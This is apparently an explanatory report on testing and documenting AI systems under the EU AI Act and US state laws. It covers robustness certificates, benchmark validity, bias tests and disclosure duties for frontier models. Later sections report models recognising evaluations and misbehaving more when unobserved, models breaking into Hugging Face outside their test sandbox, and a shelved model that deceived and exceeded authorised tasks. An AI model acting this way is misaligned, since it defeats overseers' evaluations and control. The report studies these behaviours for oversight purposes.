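One way to obtain certificates is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an exact guarantee. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the vote. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

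R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the certified radius, the size of change the answer withstands. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is bright.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy.
- pB is the probability that it gives the second most common answer.
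- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into about 1.28.

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. Moving the image by a distance δ also shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. With two possible answers, the share of copies that get the original answer can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ). In this example, moving the image by 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to about 75%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 it could reach 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

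A radius of 0.64 allows a large change to one pixel value but very little change across a whole picture. A single value can change by 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or 100 values can change by 16 steps each. A change spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is limited to less than half a step per value.

In practice, the tester has to estimate pA by running the classifier on noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 90 of 100 copies get the same answer, a 95% lower limit for pA is about 0.84, and the certified radius shrinks to about 0.49. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies do, the radius is about 0.63, but the classifier has to run 10,000 times for one image.

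The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of cases as correct at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they certified only 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 44%.

Other certificates don't need repeated runs. In a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, the scores can't change by more than L times the change in the input. If the highest score leads the next by M, no input change smaller than M / (L√2) can alter which score is highest. With M = 1 and L = 1, this radius is about 0.71. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to image models with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over earlier models of the same type.

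All these guarantees cover only small changes to pixel values. Turning an image slightly or using a different camera can change thousands of pixels by far more than the radius. The guarantees also don't ensure that an answer is right. As Brau and colleagues explain, a model that is confidently wrong about an image will stay wrong for every image nearby.

They also don't carry over easily to a CV screener. Replacing a word isn't a small numerical change like dimming a pixel. Most language models also rely on attention, a mechanism for relating the words of a text to one another, and in its standard form there is no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no model of this type certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

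A certificate also applies only to the exact model that the provider tested. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For one size of change to the images, the researchers could certify an average of 54.3% of 100 test images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

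Results were unusually sensitive at that size, since a slightly smaller change gave an average of 81.6% and a slightly larger one 22.3%. Le and Cao also used standard training, so networks trained for certification might vary less. But a provider that retrains its model can't assume the old certificates still hold, even if accuracy has hardly changed.

### Broken defences and current benchmarks

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, such as cleaning inputs or detecting suspicious ones. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a defence works against known methods of finding adversarial examples, then fails against stronger or merely better-tuned methods. The original tests gave only an upper bound on robustness, which many readers mistook for the real figure. Adversarial training, in which developers search for harmful input changes during training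 and teach the model the right answers for them, has held up better but does not guarantee robustness either.

A robustness result is only as good as the effort made to break the defence. The provider that designed the defence knows best how it works but has the most to lose from breaking it. The file should describe the search methods, how long they ran and whether the testers adapted them to the defence.

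Shared benchmarks make it harder to hide weak testing. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, tests every model with the same four methods of searching for small changes to a picture that cause a wrong classification. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 models in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% when the search could change each pixel value by up to eight of 255 steps. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.7% under the same kind of search, even though the permitted change was half as large.

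Robustness of this sort also tends to reduce accuracy. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5% accuracy, about six points more than the most robust one. Robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. Bunzel argues that researchers should always report this gap. Reporting it would also be useful in a technical file, because an employer might reasonably prefer a screener that finds more qualified people to one that is harder to fool.

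A high rank is also no evidence of general robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench against several kinds of change and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between them. All of these changes were small alterations to pictures. The provider of a CV screener has no comparable ranking and would have to build most of its tests itself.

### Faults and feedback loops

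A system can also fail because one of its parts breaks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists checks for this, including overloading the system, deliberately causing faults in realistic conditions, and confirming that backup components exist and that a person can take over.

Suppose screening software sends each CV to another company's language model, and the connection fails for 100 of 1,000 applications. If the software treats a missing score as zero, it rejects all 100, including the 16 or so qualified people it would normally have recommended. The software's provider can cut the connection during a test and check that the affected applications go to a recruiter instead of being rejected. This test takes fewer resources than most of those above, and its result is much easier to interpret.

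Feedback loops can quickly shrink a group's share of recommendations. In the worked example, group B makes up 20% of applicants but 14% of recommendations (35 of 250). Suppose the employer hires from the recommended applicants in proportion and the provider retrains the screener on those hires. If each new version reduces group B's share by the same factor of 0.7, the 35 recommendations fall to about 12 after three rounds. A real loop could be weaker or level off, but it could go unnoticed because the qualified people the screener rejects never appear in the new data.

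The provider therefore needs a test set whose answers come from a source other than recent hires, such as the panel of recruiters, and should test every new version on it before release. It can also ask recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications and add them to the training data. In the worked example, a tenth of the 750 rejected applications would contain about four qualified people, so the provider would have to collect such samples over a long period.

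A feedback loop can arise even if the model never changes, because people adapt to it. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model of loan applicants' default risk that was fair across groups at first, but after some months put marginalised groups at a disadvantage because more privileged applicants had learned how to game it. Job applicants might similarly learn which phrases a screening system scores highly, and those who can pay for advice would learn first. Retraining helps only until people adapt to the new version.

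### What only use can reveal

Before release, a provider can test its system only against changes it has thought of and can imitate. It can guess how applicants might try to influence a screener, but not which advice will spread online in two years. It also can't test the system on a future version of another company's language model, a new disease or a type of job that doesn't exist yet. An employer may start using the screener for staff the provider didn't anticipate. These changes can be found only by monitoring the system after release.

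Some monitoring takes little work because it doesn't need new reference answers. The provider can run the same 1,000 CVs through the system every month and after every known update. If the decisions change, something in the system has changed, perhaps because the supplier of the language model updated it without notice. If the results on these CVs stay the same but the share of real applicants the system recommends falls from 25% to 20%, the applicants have probably changed.

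Neither check shows whether the screener is still accurate. Fewer recommendations could mean that fewer applicants are qualified or that the screener is missing more of those who are. To find out, somebody has to judge a sample of new applications, including rejected ones.

### General or sector-specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general standard can specify what providers should test. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to all AI systems, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but it also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission itself, in its request to the standards bodies, asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can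 choose from according to a system's purpose.

One proposal has several layers. A general standard would set the principles and terms. Standards for each sector would list the changes that matter there, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The standards bodies would also keep an online collection of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and experiences, so that the advice could change faster than a formal standard can.

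For recruitment, the list might include scans, unusual layouts, applications in a second language and gaps in employment. A small provider could start from these known problems, and an inspector could ask why the provider had left one out. Two screeners would also be easier to compare if both providers had tested the same changes.

General standards are easier to write and maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues accept. The European committee is already late with a handful of them, and separate versions for hiring, credit, education and medicine would need many more experts. A new kind of system might also not fit any of these sectors.

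A general method can still find faults. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied a general catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to software that recognises emotions in faces. Technical tests revealed problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed, including inconsistent performance. They then built a more accurate and reliable version. They examined only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six areas, and stress that such a catalogue can't replace the official standards.

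Under the layered proposal, providers would have a reason to test only what is on the list, much as a Chinese chatbot provider can prepare for the 31 listed risks. The shared collection would also depend on companies reporting their failures, which few will do if competitors and inspectors can read the reports.

Much of the benefit could come from a modest general rule and a short list for each sector of changes to test. The rule could require every provider to state what should stay stable, under which changes and within what tolerance, and whether each result is an upper or a lower bound. The lists would set a minimum, and providers would have to add at least the changes identified in their own risk assessments. This would stop a provider from reporting 87% accuracy in two file formats while leaving out the 40 people whose results changed, though it would not settle whether a screener may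 change 2% or 4% of its decisions when the format changes.

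## The behaviour of general-purpose models

A CV screener does one job, so its provider can count how often it does that job well. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can summarise a contract, write software, answer a medical question or score a CV. The model's share of correct answers depends on which tasks the tester picks. Suppose a model gets 95% of contract summaries and 60% of medical questions right. A test with equal numbers of each gives 77.5%, and a test with nine summaries for every medical question gives 91.5%. Neither figure would help a hospital or a law firm much, because each needs the score for its own kind of task.

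Developers therefore publish long lists of scores, often in a system card, a longer model card that accompanies a frontier model. Regulators ask how the model behaves, which is a broader question than how accurate it is.

### What behaviour covers

Capabilities are what a model can do when someone uses it well, and limits are where it fails even then. Testers can easily underestimate a capability by giving the model poor instructions or too few tools. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) therefore calls for "model elicitation", meaning technical work to bring out everything a model can do. A company buying a model worries that the developer has overstated its abilities, while an official who wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon worries that the developer has understated them.

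A model can err by answering a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one, and China's question banks test for both errors. Uneven treatment includes giving people different advice because of their sex or ethnic origin.

Invented facts are harder to score than they look. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". OpenAI's article about the paper compared two of its 2025 models on short factual questions:

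| Result | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The first model scores slightly higher if only right answers count, but it gives almost three times as many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then giving one point for a right answer, none for no answer and minus t / (1 − t) for a wrong one. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is greater than t. At t = 50% a wrong answer loses one point, so per 100 questions the first model scores −51 and the second −4.

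A model working as an agent can run programs, send messages and use other people's computers, so its behaviour includes actions as well as answers. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Question-and-answer scores would not have revealed this risk.

### What every developer must write down

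The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Under Article 53, the technical documentation includes the results of the model's evaluation. But the minimum contents for ordinary models, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, cover matters such as architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption, and include no test results. The list for companies that build on the model, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, contains no test results either.

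The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form. The form, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), has a field for the energy used in training, to two significant figures, but none for accuracy, results by group or robustness. In its one item on bias, developers describe what they did about bias in the training data, in a recommended 200 words. Companies that build on the model don't receive that description.

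| Information | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and intended uses | On request | On request | Yes | If the developer chooses |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure, on request | Range, on request | Range | If the developer chooses |
| Training method and reasons for it | On request | On request | No | If the developer chooses |
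| Steps against bias in training data | On request | On request | No | If the developer chooses |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety report, for models with systemic risk | Yes, almost without redactions | Not under the Code | Not under the Code | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

A few practical details, such as the maximum input length, are only on the builders' list, so what builders get is not quite the strict subset that Punzi and colleagues describe.

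Article 53 requires developers to give builders documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers that sign the Code also promise to supply further necessary information on request, normally within 14 days. For example, the provider of a CV screener could ask how often the model invents qualifications. However, the developer may not have measured this, and it can withhold trade secrets.

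### The safety report on the most capable models

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from a model's high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

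Under the European Commission's Code, such a developer writes a Model Report before it puts the model on the market. Much of what the ordinary form leaves out is in this report:

- The developer describes how it intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority, what the model should refuse and the standing instructions it receives, called the system prompt.
- It gives all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and explains how it ran and scored the tests.
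- It justifies releasing the model and names foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- It attaches any available reports by outside evaluators, or explains why it used none.

GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the description of intended behaviour formalises a practice developers had already begun with OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The description lets a regulator compare what a model does with what its developer intended. Without it, an official who sees a model refuse a question about medicines can't tell whether the refusal is a fault or a policy.

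The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what kind of test the developer ran, but they are weak evidence of how often the model fails. If 10% of outputs have a serious fault, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples has one.

Developers must set their own risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the model's current level. They add a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation of the model's capabilities. Developers choose the threshold and give reasons for it, as they do for the accuracy of high-risk systems.

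For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months. The AI Office receives it with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the new powers, which include demanding documents, accessing a model to test it, and fining developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

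The European Commission says that it prefers technical discussions with developers but may use its formal powers if discussions are not enough. Its AI Office still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models.

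The AI Office may have too few staff to review critically what it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Code also gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Gao recounts that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

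No harmonised standard for these models is imminent. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet asked for one. Following the Code is a practical way to show compliance, but it doesn't create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

### California and New York

Two American states also require reports on frontier models, and their laws make more of the information public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

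Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card. They must also publish their general framework for managing these risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

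New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger.

California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of events such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply without testing whether its model treats job applicants unequally. The law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

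### What a benchmark measures

All these reports rely on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. A test called "reasoning" might mostly measure reading comprehension, or how well a model remembers similar puzzles.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. When the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were open to dispute. About 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience samples, such as questions from existing human exams. For example, questions from a mathematics competition that forbids calculators use convenient numbers. A model could do well on them and still make mistakes with the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

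Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 77% on 500 questions each. If the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is three points plus or minus about five, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

The review covers published research benchmarks, and a developer's private tests may be better or worse. The Code requires more than most of these papers provide. Evaluations of systemic risk must have "internal validity", for instance through large enough samples, and "external validity", meaning the results are a usable guide to behaviour outside the test.

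### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers appear. Training on benchmark questions is called contamination, and it is a form of leakage, like having the same patient in the training and test data. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 76%, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that it memorised any.

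To test whether models had memorised a popular school-level arithmetic benchmark, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems that matched it in difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old benchmark's text tended to show larger drops, which points to memorisation. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of memorisation, and even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems.

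New questions are expensive to write and stay fresh only until someone publishes them. Under the Code, developers promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of independent outside evaluators' tests without permission. For ordinary models, the documentation form has no question about whether the developer checked for contamination.

### Wording and marking

A model's score can change with the wording or even the punctuation of the instructions. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between a question and its answer. In the most extreme case, one 2023 model's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between formats, though a typical spread was about 7.5 points.

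Part of this variation may come from the marking. Many tests look for an exact answer, so a program checking for "B" may reject "The correct option is B". Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 sets of instructions in *Flaw or Artifact?*. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the scores varied much less. The developer should therefore report the range of scores across several wordings and how it marked the answers. The provider of a CV screener should test the exact instructions its product uses.

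Model judges also make mistakes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, choose the better of two answers. In cases where neither GPT-4 nor the human experts declared a tie, they agreed 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.

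If a judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true share = (measured share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge checks whether summaries of CVs are faithful, and it accepts 95% of faithful summaries but rejects only 70% of unfaithful ones. If 90% of one model's summaries are faithful and 80% of another's are, the judge accepts 88.5% of the first model's summaries and 82% of the second's. The measured gap between the models is then 6.5 points instead of 10, much as guessing people's ethnic groups makes a gap in recall look smaller.

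To estimate q₀ and q₁, people must mark a sample of the answers. If the judge marks some models more leniently than others, the same correction won't work for all of them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found evidence of this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, where models tended to favour their own texts. A technical file should therefore name the judge, and a developer that uses its own model as the judge needs to show that this does not inflate the scores.

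### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation.

Mistakes in the test itself also matter more when scores are near the top of the scale. MMLU, for years one of the most cited benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts check 5,700 of these questions and estimated that 6.5% contain an error, such as a wrong reference answer or no correct option. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had an error. A model that made no mistakes might therefore score only about 93.5%,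 and a higher score could partly reflect memorised wrong answers.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety arguments. If a developer argues that its model is safe because it fails a test of laboratory skills, it can't use that argument for a later model that passes. Passing doesn't prove that the later model is dangerous, since the test may have been much easier than real laboratory work. The developer then needs a harder test, and without one it can document little about the level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous.

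### When a model recognises a test

Test cases often look artificial, for example because the data is suspiciously tidy or a secret password is in plain view. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

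*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models that can recognise a test also behave differently in one. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In testing, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

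If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results could understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.4% of test cases, recognises 80% of the cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 20%, where the rate is 2%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, users would see that 2% rate, which is five times the rate in the file.

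A larger or newer test set can solve contamination, but it can't by itself stop a model from recognising a test, since a new test can look just as artificial. Developers can build tests from real conversations, or monitor a sample of actual use. The Code's description of "deception" includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Its standard of external validity also invites developers to describe how the test differs from the real world. A file that gives a misbehaviour rate should also state how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

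### A bias test and a hiring decision

Developers have often used BBQ, a benchmark by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022), to test language models for social bias. It has over 58,000 questions covering nine characteristics, including age, disability and ethnic origin. In one example, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with an app, and the model has to identify who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions do contain the answer, which shows whether a model follows a stereotype even when the text contradicts it.

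For the versions without enough information, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that name someone − 1)

If a model correctly declines to choose in 980 of 1,000 cases, and 15 of the other 20 answers follow the stereotype, its bias score is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. A model that always answers "can't tell" scores zero. A CV screener can't decline to choose, because it has to rate every applicant.

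Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave several models CVs that differed in the applicant's apparent race or sex and asked whom to interview. With simple instructions, including a request not to discriminate, the models treated the groups about equally. When they added realistic details, such as a company description from a careers page and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. A developer that reported only the results from the simple instructions would have missed these differences.

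Even so, comparing names doesn't measure recall, since people in group B may also describe their experience differently.

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found that telling a model about the user's background made almost no difference to its score on knowledge questions. When users asked what salary to request in a negotiation, however, the suggested figures differed markedly between groups. Salary figures can be compared directly, but Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, point out that bias in free text can lie in tone, caution or detail. They propose sending the same request with different personal characteristics and comparing eight measurable features of the answers, though this test can only find bias that affects the chosen features.

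### Two records that developers wrote themselves

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

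OpenAI evidently took the tests seriously, because it gave up a product launch over the results. A developer that controls every test can still find bad results and act on them. But outsiders learned of the failure through the press and can't judge how large it was, whether OpenAI set the standard beforehand, or how narrowly earlier models passed. Under the Code, the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a shelved model may never have one.

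A regulator would also want the earlier failed results when assessing a successor model. A pass on the same tests is good news if the developer fixed the underlying behaviour, but not if it adjusted the model until those particular tests stopped failing, which is tuning on the test set. The successor's score would look the same in both cases. There is no public evidence that OpenAI tuned a model this way, but a regulator could not rule it out from a record that begins with the version on sale.

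In the other case, the developer did publish a report. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report in November and concluded that it understated the acceleration. METR had access to internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

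An ordinary reader of the August report could hardly have found this. METR's finding shows why somebody outside the company needs to see the data as well as the conclusion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Honest people can reach different estimates from the same data, because research speed has no obvious unit and a company can produce far more code without making discoveries faster.

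Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. The Code handles this better on paper, because a company can't use commercial secrecy to withhold parts of a Model Report from the AI Office. It is unclear, though, whether 36 people can match METR's review for every developer.

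### From a model to a system built on it

A company that builds a CV screener on a language model adds its own instructions, software for reading CVs, a cut-off score and perhaps a database of job descriptions. Each of these affects who gets an interview. If the software extracts 95% of CVs correctly and the model judges 90% of those well, only about 86% of all CVs are both extracted correctly and judged well. The screener's provider would therefore still need to do its own measurement of recall for group B, even with a perfect account of the model.

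The system can also change while the model stays the same. In an illustration by Paul and Nandy, a company rebuilds the document collection that its financial chatbot searches. The chatbot's rate of invented facts rises from 4% to 9%, but nothing triggers a new conformity assessment because the company has not changed the model.

The law divides responsibility along the same line. The model's developer answers to the AI Office, mainly for systemic risks, while the screener's provider usually answers to a national authority for accuracy, bias and robustness in hiring. Gao reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for market surveillance. The AI Office handles cases about systems itself where one company made both the model and the system. The procedural rules for those cases were still a draft in November, when the Future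 of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

An employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot is in the weakest position, because it probably counts as the provider of a high-risk system but has no test set and no influence over the model. If the chatbot's developer has ruled out high-risk uses, the employer may get only a system card. That card could contain excellent scores in law, medicine and mathematics but no figures on choosing between candidates for a nursing job.

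## How the record is made, kept current and checked

The provider of a high-risk system has to document how it obtained the system's scores, so a system card that only reports excellent scores would not be enough. Much of the required content originated in two voluntary documents that researchers proposed several years before the AI Act.

### From datasheets to legal files

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, stating the conditions under which it works. The researchers wanted dataset creators to record similar information, such as why they collected the data, how they labelled them and which uses would be unsuitable. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the design of model cards to food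 nutrition labels as well as electronics datasheets.

A model card helps people decide whether to use a model, but a legal file also has to convince a sceptical outsider, possibly years later. If a model card gives the CV screener's recall as 80%, the legal file should let an inspector trace that figure to one version of the screener and one version of the test set. The file also needs a reason for choosing recall and the signature of the person responsible for the test, and the provider has to keep it for ten years.

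Paul and Nandy point out that model cards also go out of date, because a card stays the same when a system's rate of invented facts rises. Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to describe relevant changes over the system's life, so a provider can't simply replace an old figure with a new one.

### Deciding what to test

Annex IV lists what the file must contain but gives little help with producing it. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide that goes through the annex item by item. The guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the rules with help from the authorities. Some of its legal details predate the July 2026 amendment, but its advice on testing is still useful.

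Buscemi and colleagues divided the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 48 smaller ones and listed 66 activities for verifying them. These activities are either tests, which measure how a system behaves, or controls, which check how the company works, for instance whether it keeps old versions of its records. Each activity targets the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

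The provider starts by defining the system's intended purpose. AESIA recommends stating the use, its context and the conditions under which the system should operate. "Supports recruitment" would be too broad for the CV screener, because the provider would then need evidence for nurses, drivers and lawyers. Testers can work out which applications they need from a description such as "recommends applicants for office job interviews, with a recruiter making the decision".

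Next, the provider lists the risks and, where possible, turns each one into a claim that a test could prove false. The risk that the screener fails to recommend qualified people in group B might become the claim that it recommends at least 75% of the qualified applicants in each group. Each claim needs a metric, a test set and a tolerance. Some risks are hard to state this way. For example, the provider can watch some recruiters use the screener to see whether they trust it too much, but a single pass mark would be hard to justify.

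The provider should also write down its assumptions, since they can reveal risks that a list of metrics would miss. AESIA gives the example of an employee promotion system that looks for positive words such as "efficient" and scores them by how often they occur. Anyone who reads that assumption can ask whether managers use the same words about women and men.

Providers also need to record trade-offs. In another of AESIA's examples, a system decides who receives public aid, and a mistaken refusal could leave a family without support. The provider accepts a slightly higher rate of wrong approvals to make such refusals less likely. In its file, it explains why it had to compromise, how it did so and what the consequences are.

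All of this should be in a dated plan before the test begins, so that nobody can fit the pass mark to the results.

### Running the test and writing it down

Before testing, the provider fixes the version of everything that could affect the result. For the CV screener, that means the language model, its instructions, the software that extracts text from CVs, the cut-off score and the test data. If somebody corrects 20 of the recruiters' answers in the test data, recall may change even though the screener is the same.

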